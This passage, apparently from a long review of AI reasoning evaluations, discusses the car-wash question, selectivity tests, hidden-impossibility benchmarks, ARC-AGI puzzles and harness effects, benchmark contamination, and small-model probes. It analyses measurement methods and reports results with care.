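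P(success) = q^(2ⁿ − 1)

Suppose q, the chance of getting each move right, is 0.999. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is then 88% with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12. The model is equally accurate on every move, even though its results look like a sudden collapse on a chart. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for 10 disks by hand would probably make a mistake too. A model that can run code needs only a few lines to solve the puzzle.

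Still, part of the Apple result holds up. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes new tests in which the models could work through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which eased the output limit. They still had trouble at around eight disks (255 moves). So the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure by hand, and longer reasoning didn't help on every puzzle. But a collapse on the Tower of Hanoi can't show that a model isn't reasoning. On the solvable versions of River Crossing, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs, so the earlier collapse on that puzzle was largely an artefact.

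### Whether to walk or drive

The chatbots that advised Anuradha Weeraman to walk his car to the repair shop failed a variant of a question that became famous in February 2026. In the usual version, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive.

*洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), published on the Taiwanese site ETtoday on 13 February, reported that a screenshot from X had already gone viral. It showed ChatGPT recommending walking to a car wash 50 metres away, partly because the car might get dirty on the way. When a Taiwanese influencer tried the question, ChatGPT again recommended walking, while Gemini recommended driving and asked whether he planned to wash the car by telekinesis. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post, which Li and colleagues date to 15 February, two days after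 the ETtoday report. The person who posted it had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, tested the question more systematically for Opper, a company that sells access to models. Each model had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times:

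| Correct answers out of 10 | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama models |

The models were right in 106 of 530 attempts (20%). Some wrong answers came close. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but chose walking. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving in the single initial run, but only because it had calculated that the food a walker needs causes more pollution than a 50-metre drive. In the ten later runs, it made the same calculation but recommended walking every time.

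Defenders of the models replied that people would fail too. Wunderlich had a polling company ask 10,000 people the same question, with the same two options, and 71.5% chose to drive. That is far above the models' average, but seven models did better.

The respondents' score is surprisingly low for a question that supposedly tests what every human knows. Some people may have clicked without reading, but for that to explain every wrong answer, about 57% of the respondents would have had to click at random. That seems too many, so quite a few people were probably misled by the short distance themselves.

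People make this kind of mistake on other questions. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs ten cents, although it costs five. This mistake doesn't mean that they can't subtract. A wrong answer to a trick question is therefore weak evidence that a model or a person lacks an ability.

GPT-5's seven out of ten is also hard to compare with people's 71.5% because each person answered only once. Most people might always say "drive" and a minority always "walk", whereas GPT-5 gave both answers to the same question, which few people would do. That inconsistency is a separate problem for anyone who has to rely on the answer.

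Newer models do better, but not uniformly. For *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks collected 89 chatbot answers between March and May 2026 to a version of the question that set the distance at 100 feet. Of these, 34 were wrong, including 21 of the 51 in the last batch, from 3 May. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. Mistral's new default model did worse than the one it replaced, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models failed in all three of its modes. The blogger tested each setting only once or a few times, and the project's methodology page, *The Carwash Test*, treats each result as a snapshot, so individual results could easily change on another day.

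In a later poll of 50 models by Opper, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of the 49 votes were for walking, the wrong answer. Opper's *The car wash is 50m away* replaced "drive" with "take my car", and all six models in a smaller panel answered correctly. The rewording probably helps because it mentions the car as something to bring along. But the two panels differed, and one of the six models referred to the viral test in its answer, so it had evidently seen the question before.

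### Whether the answer changes when it should

A right answer is weaker evidence once a question is famous. Li and colleagues noticed a deeper problem that applies even to questions nobody has heard of. A model might say "drive" because it has worked out that the car has to be at the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe answer whenever somebody asks. To tell the two apart, we can ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understands the situation should say "walk".

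They wrote 100 pairs of questions on this principle. In one version, an unstated requirement rules out the convenient option, and in the other, a small edit removes the requirement. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, turns something too heavy to carry into something a person can pick up. At least four of five human raters had to agree on the right choice for each version, and the edit had to reverse it. Li and colleagues then asked each model seven times and calculated its selectivity:

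S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses that option when the requirement is removed. A model that is always right has a selectivity of 1. A model that always says "drive" gets every question of the usual kind right, but its selectivity is 0.

| | Demanding option when needed | Demanding option when not needed | Selectivity |
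|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models chose the demanding option when it was unnecessary more often than they missed the requirement that called for it. Tests that contain only car-wash-type questions therefore make every model look better than it is. Claude Opus 4.6 would get a perfect score and rank first on such a test, but it ranks fourth by selectivity.

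The human scores are inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions, dropping any on which the raters disagreed too much. Even so, the strongest models score close to the raters, and the gap is much smaller than one would expect from the viral screenshots.

The car-wash failure hasn't disappeared, though. Li and colleagues sorted the requirements into five types. When the requirement was that an object be at the destination, the models chose the demanding option 73% of the time when it was needed, compared with 92 to 100% for the other types. GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. When somebody wanted new tyres fitted across the street, the models said to drive in 46% of their answers on average.

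Li and colleagues also examined how the distance affects the choice. They took seven models whose weights are public and calculated how strongly each one favoured "walk" over "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive s means that the model favours walking. The measurements covered the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. As distance increased, s fell in much the same way for both trips, though it was lower for the car wash. If a model treated the car's presence as a strict requirement, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance. In six of the seven models, it was positive at short distances, and these models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

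The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. It treated the requirement in the same way as the models that got the question wrong.

This is the most detailed evidence for the suspicion that models can be right for the wrong reasons. An important limit is that the models had to choose immediately, without writing out any reasoning. A person forced to answer in half a second might also weigh the short distance against a vague sense that the car matters.

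### Missing abilities and unused ones

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone can do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A tired accountant who adds a column wrongly has a lapse in performance. The distinction matters for language models because a model that lacks an ability may need a new way of training, while one that has the ability but doesn't use it may need only a better prompt or more time.

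The car question gives a clear case of unused ability. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short prompt, called STAR, with instructions for structuring its reasoning. With this prompt alone, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials, and in all of another 100. When the same instructions were placed inside a long prompt from a commercial product, it answered correctly in 6 of 20 trials, and with a different long prompt it never did.

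In the condition with six right answers, the model's responses in seven trials included the decisive fact that the car had to be there, but five of those seven didn't recommend driving.

More time to reason can have a similar effect. According to chorrocks, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 answered wrongly with thinking off and correctly with it on, but GPT-5.4 was wrong both times. With thinking off, all four gave the same wrong answer word for word, so these shouldn't count as four independent failures. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, likewise says the models that fail are typically small or have thinking off.

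Longer reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this error, however. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning, but then classified the question as a riddle and answered that the user should walk. In May, it still classified the question as a riddle but answered correctly.

Wu and colleagues make the broadest claim of this kind, that models have the necessary common sense but misleading details suppress it. Their benchmark contains 1,145 requests with hidden impossibilities, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%.

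To check whether the models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers took the cases in which four of them had detected the problem but helped anyway, and asked again in other ways. When asked about the impossibility without the original request, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

That shows the models knew the relevant facts in those cases, which is hardly surprising, since they had already noticed the problem. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, noticed the problem and complied in 13.2% of all cases, but gave no sign of noticing anything in 41.1%. Wu and colleagues didn't run the same check on those more common failures, so the claim that most failures come from suppressed knowledge goes beyond their evidence.

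They also report that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, complied in 86.2% of the cases in which it had recognized the trap, but this figure leaves out the cases in which it recognized the trap and refused. Including those lowers the figure to about 56%, so the model often, but not nearly always, goes along with a request it has identified as impossible.

Wu and colleagues also told two models to check first whether a request was feasible, and scores rose substantially. But every request in the benchmark is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models, using questions both with and without a hidden requirement. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable gain in selectivity, a small one of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1. So prompts that seem to improve common sense may mostly make models object more often.

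### Rules for a fair comparison

A claim about human-like reasoning requires, at minimum, testing people on the same items in the same format. Wu and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know how many of their traps a person would miss on a quick reading. They also rewrote their requests until a strong model failed on them. The 54.8% shows that many such traps exist, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails at ordinary requests.

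A single answer isn't enough either. A model that is right 70% of the time will score 100% on most single trials and 0% on the rest. Even ten right answers in a row leave considerable doubt, since a model with a true success rate of 75% would do that about one time in 18. A hundred in a row, as with the STAR prompt, is much stronger evidence.

A fair comparison also requires giving people and models comparable time and tools. Wunderlich's respondents chose between two buttons and probably had little patience, while the models ran on each provider's default settings. GPT-5.2 never got the question right on those settings, although chorrocks found that it could with thinking switched on. Comparing an attentive person with a model that has thinking off mostly measures the effect of the settings. The same is true of comparing a person who has a pencil with a model that has to write out a thousand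 moves without a program.

Some people object that the car question is unclear, since the car may already be at the car wash, or the person may only want to ask about prices. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, thinks such questions test whether a model can infer what the user wants, which people do mainly from experience. The best remedy is to keep only questions on which independent raters agree, as Li and colleagues did. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the ambiguous requests that people make every day.

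Careless scoring can also make a model appear to fail in the way researchers are looking for. Many studies use a language model to mark the answers, and Li and colleagues tested one such judge. When they told it about the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the requirement no longer applied. It made no mistakes on 480 responses when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

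### What a remaining failure shows

Under the scattered-gaps reading, failures that remain in a fair test should cluster around particular deficits. The results on everyday choices partly fit this. Models miss a hidden requirement mainly when an object has to be at the destination, and two of the ten models hardly miss it at all. The strongest models are about as selective as the raters, and harmless extra details barely affect them, which fits the small losses expected under this reading.

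Other results fit the different-competence reading better. The models chose the demanding option unnecessarily at similar rates for all five types of requirement, which looks more like a general habit of caution than a separate gap. One ability appeared in all 100 trials with one prompt and in none of 20 with another, so it seems to depend on cues in a way that a competent person's ability doesn't. A defender of the scattered-gaps reading could answer that a single deficit, such as not checking whether a plan achieves its goal, would produce much the same pattern.

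Someone who favours the reading that there is no single distance to general intelligence would count the two kinds of error separately. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B were each too cautious on 19 of the 100 pairs, but GPT-OSS-120B also missed the requirement on 14, while Claude Opus 4.6 never consistently missed one. Which model is better depends on the job. Unnecessary caution about a car wastes a little petrol, but in a warehouse or a clinic it could be expensive.

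The perturbation studies were stronger evidence for the different-competence reading in 2023 and 2024 than they are now. The early drops in performance were large, occurred in areas where models had good scores, and affected all the leading models. In 2026, the large drops occur mostly on tasks that researchers designed to trick models, or when models have to answer immediately.

The two readings differ most clearly in what they predict after developers fix a failure. If developers train a model to notice that a car has to be at the car wash, the scattered-gaps reading implies that the model should also start noticing that a bicycle has to be at the shop to be repaired. It should not start insisting that a customer bring the bicycle just to buy a lock.

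## Tests of learning on unfamiliar tasks

A reworded puzzle is still a familiar kind of puzzle, so a more direct test of general ability is to give a model a task unlike any it has seen and measure how quickly it learns. The best-known such tests are the ARC-AGI puzzles and games. The best models' scores on the two newer versions rose from very low to very high between May 2025 and September 2026, and people disagree about why.

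### Why Chollet measures learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough training data or building in the right knowledge. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every human player and be useless at anything else. He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to become good at unfamiliar tasks.

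If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, the one that needed fewer rounds of practice is more intelligent by Chollet's measure, provided it didn't start with more relevant knowledge. If its developer had written a winning strategy into it, its quick progress would be little evidence of intelligence. The measure therefore has to account for a system's prior knowledge, how much it practised, and how far the new task is from anything it has practised.

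Prior knowledge is hard to equalize between a person and a model trained on much of the internet. Chollet addresses this by using tasks that need only core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple counting and basic geometry. Children typically have this knowledge before age four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). A model's training should therefore give it little advantage on these tasks, so researchers can use them to test claims like Sutskever's that models generalize much worse than people.

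*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical objection that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class. Chollet's tests so far consist of coloured grids, although his definition covers a whole range of tasks.

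### Puzzles on coloured grids

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published with the 2019 paper, uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows pairs of grids, typically three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result. They get two attempts at each new grid, and the score is the percentage they solve.

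Here is an invented puzzle in this format. In the first example, a blue square moves from the top row of a three-row grid to the bottom row. The rule could be that squares fall to the bottom or that they move down two rows. In the second example, the grid has five rows and the square still ends up at the bottom, which rules out moving down two rows. In the third, a grey bar lies across the middle, and the square stops on top of it. The test grid has two squares above a bar, one of them directly over a gap in the bar. A person who has thought of falling objects will quickly see that this square falls through the gap.

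Two people tried the original private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and solved 97% and 98%, and between them they solved all of them. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take more steps to work out. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Untrained members of the public tested the puzzles, and at least two of them solved each one in the final set, but this doesn't mean that any one person would solve them all. The average score of 64.2% that Morris and colleagues used for ARC-AGI-1 is probably closer to what an ordinary person would get.

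For years, the best approach to ARC-AGI-1 was a program that tried huge numbers of possible rules. This approach won the first competition in 2020 with a score of about 20%. Language models did poorly until OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length in late 2024. But o3 scored only 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. In a table of that year's models from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, o3 scored 6.5% with more reasoning, and Claude Opus 4 had the highest score, 8.6%.

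Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% in late 2025. The company Poetiq then wrapped the model in software that repeatedly checked and revised its answers, which raised the score to 54% and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI reports a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in its own September 2026 table.

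### Games without instructions

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small turn-based games, which *Schema* (2026) divides into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for official testing and 55 private ones for competitions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells them what the controls do or how to win. According to ARC Prize's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

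In the game s5i5, clicking certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured mechanisms. A first-time player has to discover this, perhaps by clicking around until a mechanism grows and then looking for the cell that shrinks it. They also have to guess which arrangement will end the level and find an order of changes that leads to it.

While playing, Astra invented a compact notation for the game and used it to keep notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of them. One is a list of the controls with their coordinates. Another is a plan to extend the part with colour 8 to length 3, retract the part with colour 10 to length 2, and then shorten the first part to length 1.

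The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a, where a is larger than h, the model's score for that level is:

level score = (h / a)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level counts as an action, so a model can't experiment without adding to its action count. Only actions in the game count, so there is no penalty for thinking longer.

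The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 comes from about 500 members of the public. At launch, the second-best of ten first-time players set the baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize now uses the median number of actions among people who completed the level. The median is easier to match but still demanding, because it excludes everyone who got stuck.

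The claim that "humans can solve 100% of the environments" doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Bedi's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026) gives a human baseline of 95.4% for the same games. The two figures are presumably based on different players or attempts, and the date when models passed people depends heavily on which one we use.

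The best models scored below 1% at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in the March report and 0.50% in the April revision, after the scoring changed, so the later figure is the fairer starting point. According to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the record then rose to 1.5% with Opus 4.8 and to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with ARC Prize's Standard harness.

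Much of the 37% that Astra missed probably comes from levels it didn't finish. ARC Prize had expected models that solved a game to need many more actions than people, but found that once a leading model understands the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra would also score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, but its results were probably less even than that.

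### Where the 99.9% came from

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long, it condenses the record (a process called compaction). ARC Prize tested both with six levels of reasoning effort:

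| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Oddly, with the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because a model with its private reasoning switched off puts more of its thinking into the notes, which it can still read on the next move.

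OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 frames. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text.

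The adapter contains no rules or strategies for any game, so the model must work them out itself. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a few notes would play badly too. But remembering what one has worked out is part of learning, and the adapter provides much of that memory. The 99.9% score therefore reflects the model and its memory system together. The 62.7% score is better evidence of how well Astra manages with little help, as ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do.

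Better memory isn't enough by itself, since Sol still failed most of the test with much the same memory features. ARC Prize also adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness with memory and tools for running code, but it scored only 5.2% on the public games in May, according to the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The models available that spring apparently couldn't use such memory and tools well.

Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% using the company's open-source harness, compared with 30.16% officially. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is right, much of the shortfall in the official score was due to factors outside the model.

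Other harnesses contain knowledge of the games. ARC Prize built as much human knowledge as it could into one harness and got 95.3% on the public games. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In these cases, the people who wrote the harnesses had done much of the learning.

Chollet takes a similar position in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch, 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used a different harness for each model. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

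With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. By ARC Prize's measure, it learned the games more efficiently than people do. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

More important for Chollet's argument, the action count includes only the experience a model gets during the game, not what it practised in training. Two models that took the same number of actions would look equally efficient, even if one had already played a million similar games and the other had never seen a game. The meaning of Astra's result therefore depends on how new the games were to it.

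### General improvement or practice at puzzles

ARC Prize believes that practice helped models master the two older tests, whether or not developers intended this. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a supposedly new puzzle may closely resemble one from training.

ARC Prize cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that the model was trained on ARC-AGI material. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the right colours for those numbers in ARC-AGI. This makes the exposure clear, but doesn't show how much it raised the score. Exposure isn't surprising, since some of the puzzles have been public since 2019.

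Very small networks provide stronger evidence that practice can produce high scores. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, which is tiny compared with most language models. The company trained it from scratch on ARC data in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The network can only do ARC puzzles, and its score fell to about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's argument that practice can produce skill without general intelligence thus applies to his own first test. This doesn't show that the leading models gained their skill in the same way, since they can also do many other things.

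Chollet and colleagues think reasoning models are reliable where the training data cover a subject well and a program can check the answers. They call "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description because, in their view, the unevenness follows from where models have had the right training. They also say human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in the same way. That contrast is too strong, because a doctor reasons far better about a rash than about a tax return. If their theory of models is right, games that need no specialist knowledge and appear in no training data should stay hard for models.

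Astra's score is a serious problem for this theory unless its training included many similar games. To reduce that risk, ARC Prize kept 110 of the 135 games private and required each new game to differ from existing video games and from its other games. It also had a program play each game at random for up to a million steps to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

ARC Prize's practical test of whether two games differed was fairly weak, though. It excluded near-duplicates but would allow many games that were new only in detail. Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If each separate program had 1,000 lines and the joint program had 1,100, the joint program would be only 45% shorter than the other two combined, so the games would pass as different even though the separate programs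 could share 90% of their code.

The best evidence on targeted training concerns Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, although Fable-class models had scored only around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

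Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from that type of game, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result could be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve across Witness as a whole. Opus 5 probably got better at unfamiliar games in general and got an extra boost on ARC-AGI-3, but one private benchmark isn't enough to determine the size of each gain.

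Some of the rise may also come from models getting better at perceiving the games. People see a picture of the game, while the models in these tests receive each frame as thousands of characters of text, which makes an object's shape hard to make out. ARC Prize wanted the games to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. The Decoder concluded that perception wasn't the bottleneck because Opus 4.6 succeeded with a hand-made harness, but that follows only if the harness didn't help the model perceive the frames.

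Tests outside the ARC series provide some evidence of general improvement. OpenAI mentions that Ethan Mollick showed Sol beating a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Sol played using OpenAI's coding software, which may have helped it, and the game is a sequel, so some of the rules may have been familiar. Even so, the game is very different from ARC's grids of coloured cells.

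To separate these explanations better, researchers could build new sets of games after a model's training has finished, some that look and play much like the public ARC-AGI-3 games and others that differ much more. If the model has improved in general, it should beat its predecessor by similar margins on every set, but if it has mainly practised, the margin should shrink as the games become less familiar. Testers would have to use the same harness throughout, or they could mistake better memory for better learning.

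A developer could learn more by training two copies of a model, one with puzzle games and one without, and comparing them on all the collections. The comparison could also show whether practice on such games makes a model better at learning other things. Ning expects something like that improvement. He says that in coding, models first mastered simple benchmarks, then did well in competitions with fresh problems, and now work as coding agents. If practice at puzzles carries over to other tasks in the same way, the two explanations overlap, and training for the test will have made models more general.

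For now, Astra's results fit the scattered-gaps reading better than the early results did. Giving Astra better memory but no information about the games raised its score from 62.7% to nearly 100%, much as we would expect if one missing ability had been holding back a capable learner. The evidence from Witness is a reason for caution, since the different-competence reading predicts this kind of weakness when familiar rules appear in unfamiliar combinations. Testing Astra on games far from the ARC format would be much more informative than another few points on ARC-AGI-3.

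### Learning that lasts

Astra's weights are frozen during the test, so it learns each ARC-AGI-3 game entirely in its context window. The test therefore measures how well models learn in context over a short period. ARC Prize designed the games for people to finish within about 20 minutes, and most take only a few minutes. ARC Prize also says the games are much simpler than the real world because they have fixed rules and clear endings, which is one reason it doesn't call Astra AGI.

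Some systems do change their weights while solving a puzzle. In test-time training, a system trains on the examples in a new puzzle before answering. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24%, built on this method. CompressARC starts each puzzle with an untrained network of 76,000 parameters. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. These systems show that a network can learn from a handful of examples by changing its weights. But CompressARC doesn't accumulate skill, because it starts over with each puzzle.

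The simplest way to preserve what a model learns is to write it down. Bedi had GPT-5.6 write manuals on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and gave them to Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model. Flash's score rose from 37.33% to 96.42%, according to Agno, the company that published the experiment. GPT-5.6 had already won every level of those games, so Flash's task was closer to reading a walkthrough than to learning a new game. The experiment still shows that models can pass on what they have learned without changing their weights.

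Such notes could make up for some of the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked in Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, though Byrnes doubts that they can replace years of learning. A person who has played 50 unfamiliar games will probably start the next one with better ideas about what to try, even if none of the old rules apply. Researchers could test whether a model improves in this way by giving it a long series of new games in random order, letting it keep any notes it makes, and checking whether it needs fewer actions on the later games than a copy that starts each one without notes. Spacing the games weeks apart would also show whether the learning lasts.

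## Evidence from inside the models

All the tests described so far are based on a model's answers. But two models can give the same answers by different methods, and the method determines how they handle new cases. Suppose one program adds numbers column by column, and another looks up the answer in a stored table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Both get full marks on any test in that range, but only the first can add 236 and 159, because that sum isn't in the second program's table.

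Between these extremes, a model could have many narrow rules that each cover some of the cases. It would fail wherever no rule applied or the rules conflicted, which needn't be where people find the problems hard. A single faulty procedure fails in a more regular pattern. For example, an addition program that omits the carrying step gets every sum that requires carrying wrong, and one repair fixes them all. Reusable procedures would therefore support the scattered-gaps reading, and a patchwork of narrow rules would support the different-competence reading.

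### A puzzle model that fails on easy boards

Small models are the easiest to study because the researcher knows exactly what they were trained on. Bhatia trained a small GPT from scratch to predict the next symbol in written solutions to the 15 puzzle, the sliding-tile game. He used an ordinary algorithm to solve a million random boards and wrote each game with 17 symbols, one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for the end of the game. The first 16 symbols describe the starting board, and the symbols after that give the tiles in the order they slide, up to the full stop.

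The model reproduced the algorithm's exact moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards, solved two others by another route, and failed on the last two. The puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

Yet when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from finished, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did much the same on a board that was already solved, where it should have ended the game at once. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so its confidence gave no warning of the errors.

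Bhatia traces the failure to the training data. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the million training boards probably didn't include any easy ones. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem, because someone who drew a new random board every second would wait about 8,000 years for one of the boards the model failed on.

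A shortage of easy boards doesn't fully explain the failure, because every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from finished. Training therefore included a million such boards, each at the end of a game. The model nearly always finishes its own games correctly, but it fails when the same board comes at the start. The tiles are identical in both cases, so the model must be relying on something besides their position, perhaps how long the game has been going.

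The experiment shows that a model can score 99.9% on unseen problems and still lack a method that a six-year-old could apply. It doesn't show that large language models have similar gaps, because they learn from far more varied material, and adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this one.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later found the law that explains the ellipses and also applies to problems unrelated to planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

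They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had already learned this law should need only a few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the model a little extra training on forces and examined its predictions for the remaining cases. They call this an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the examples fit more than one.

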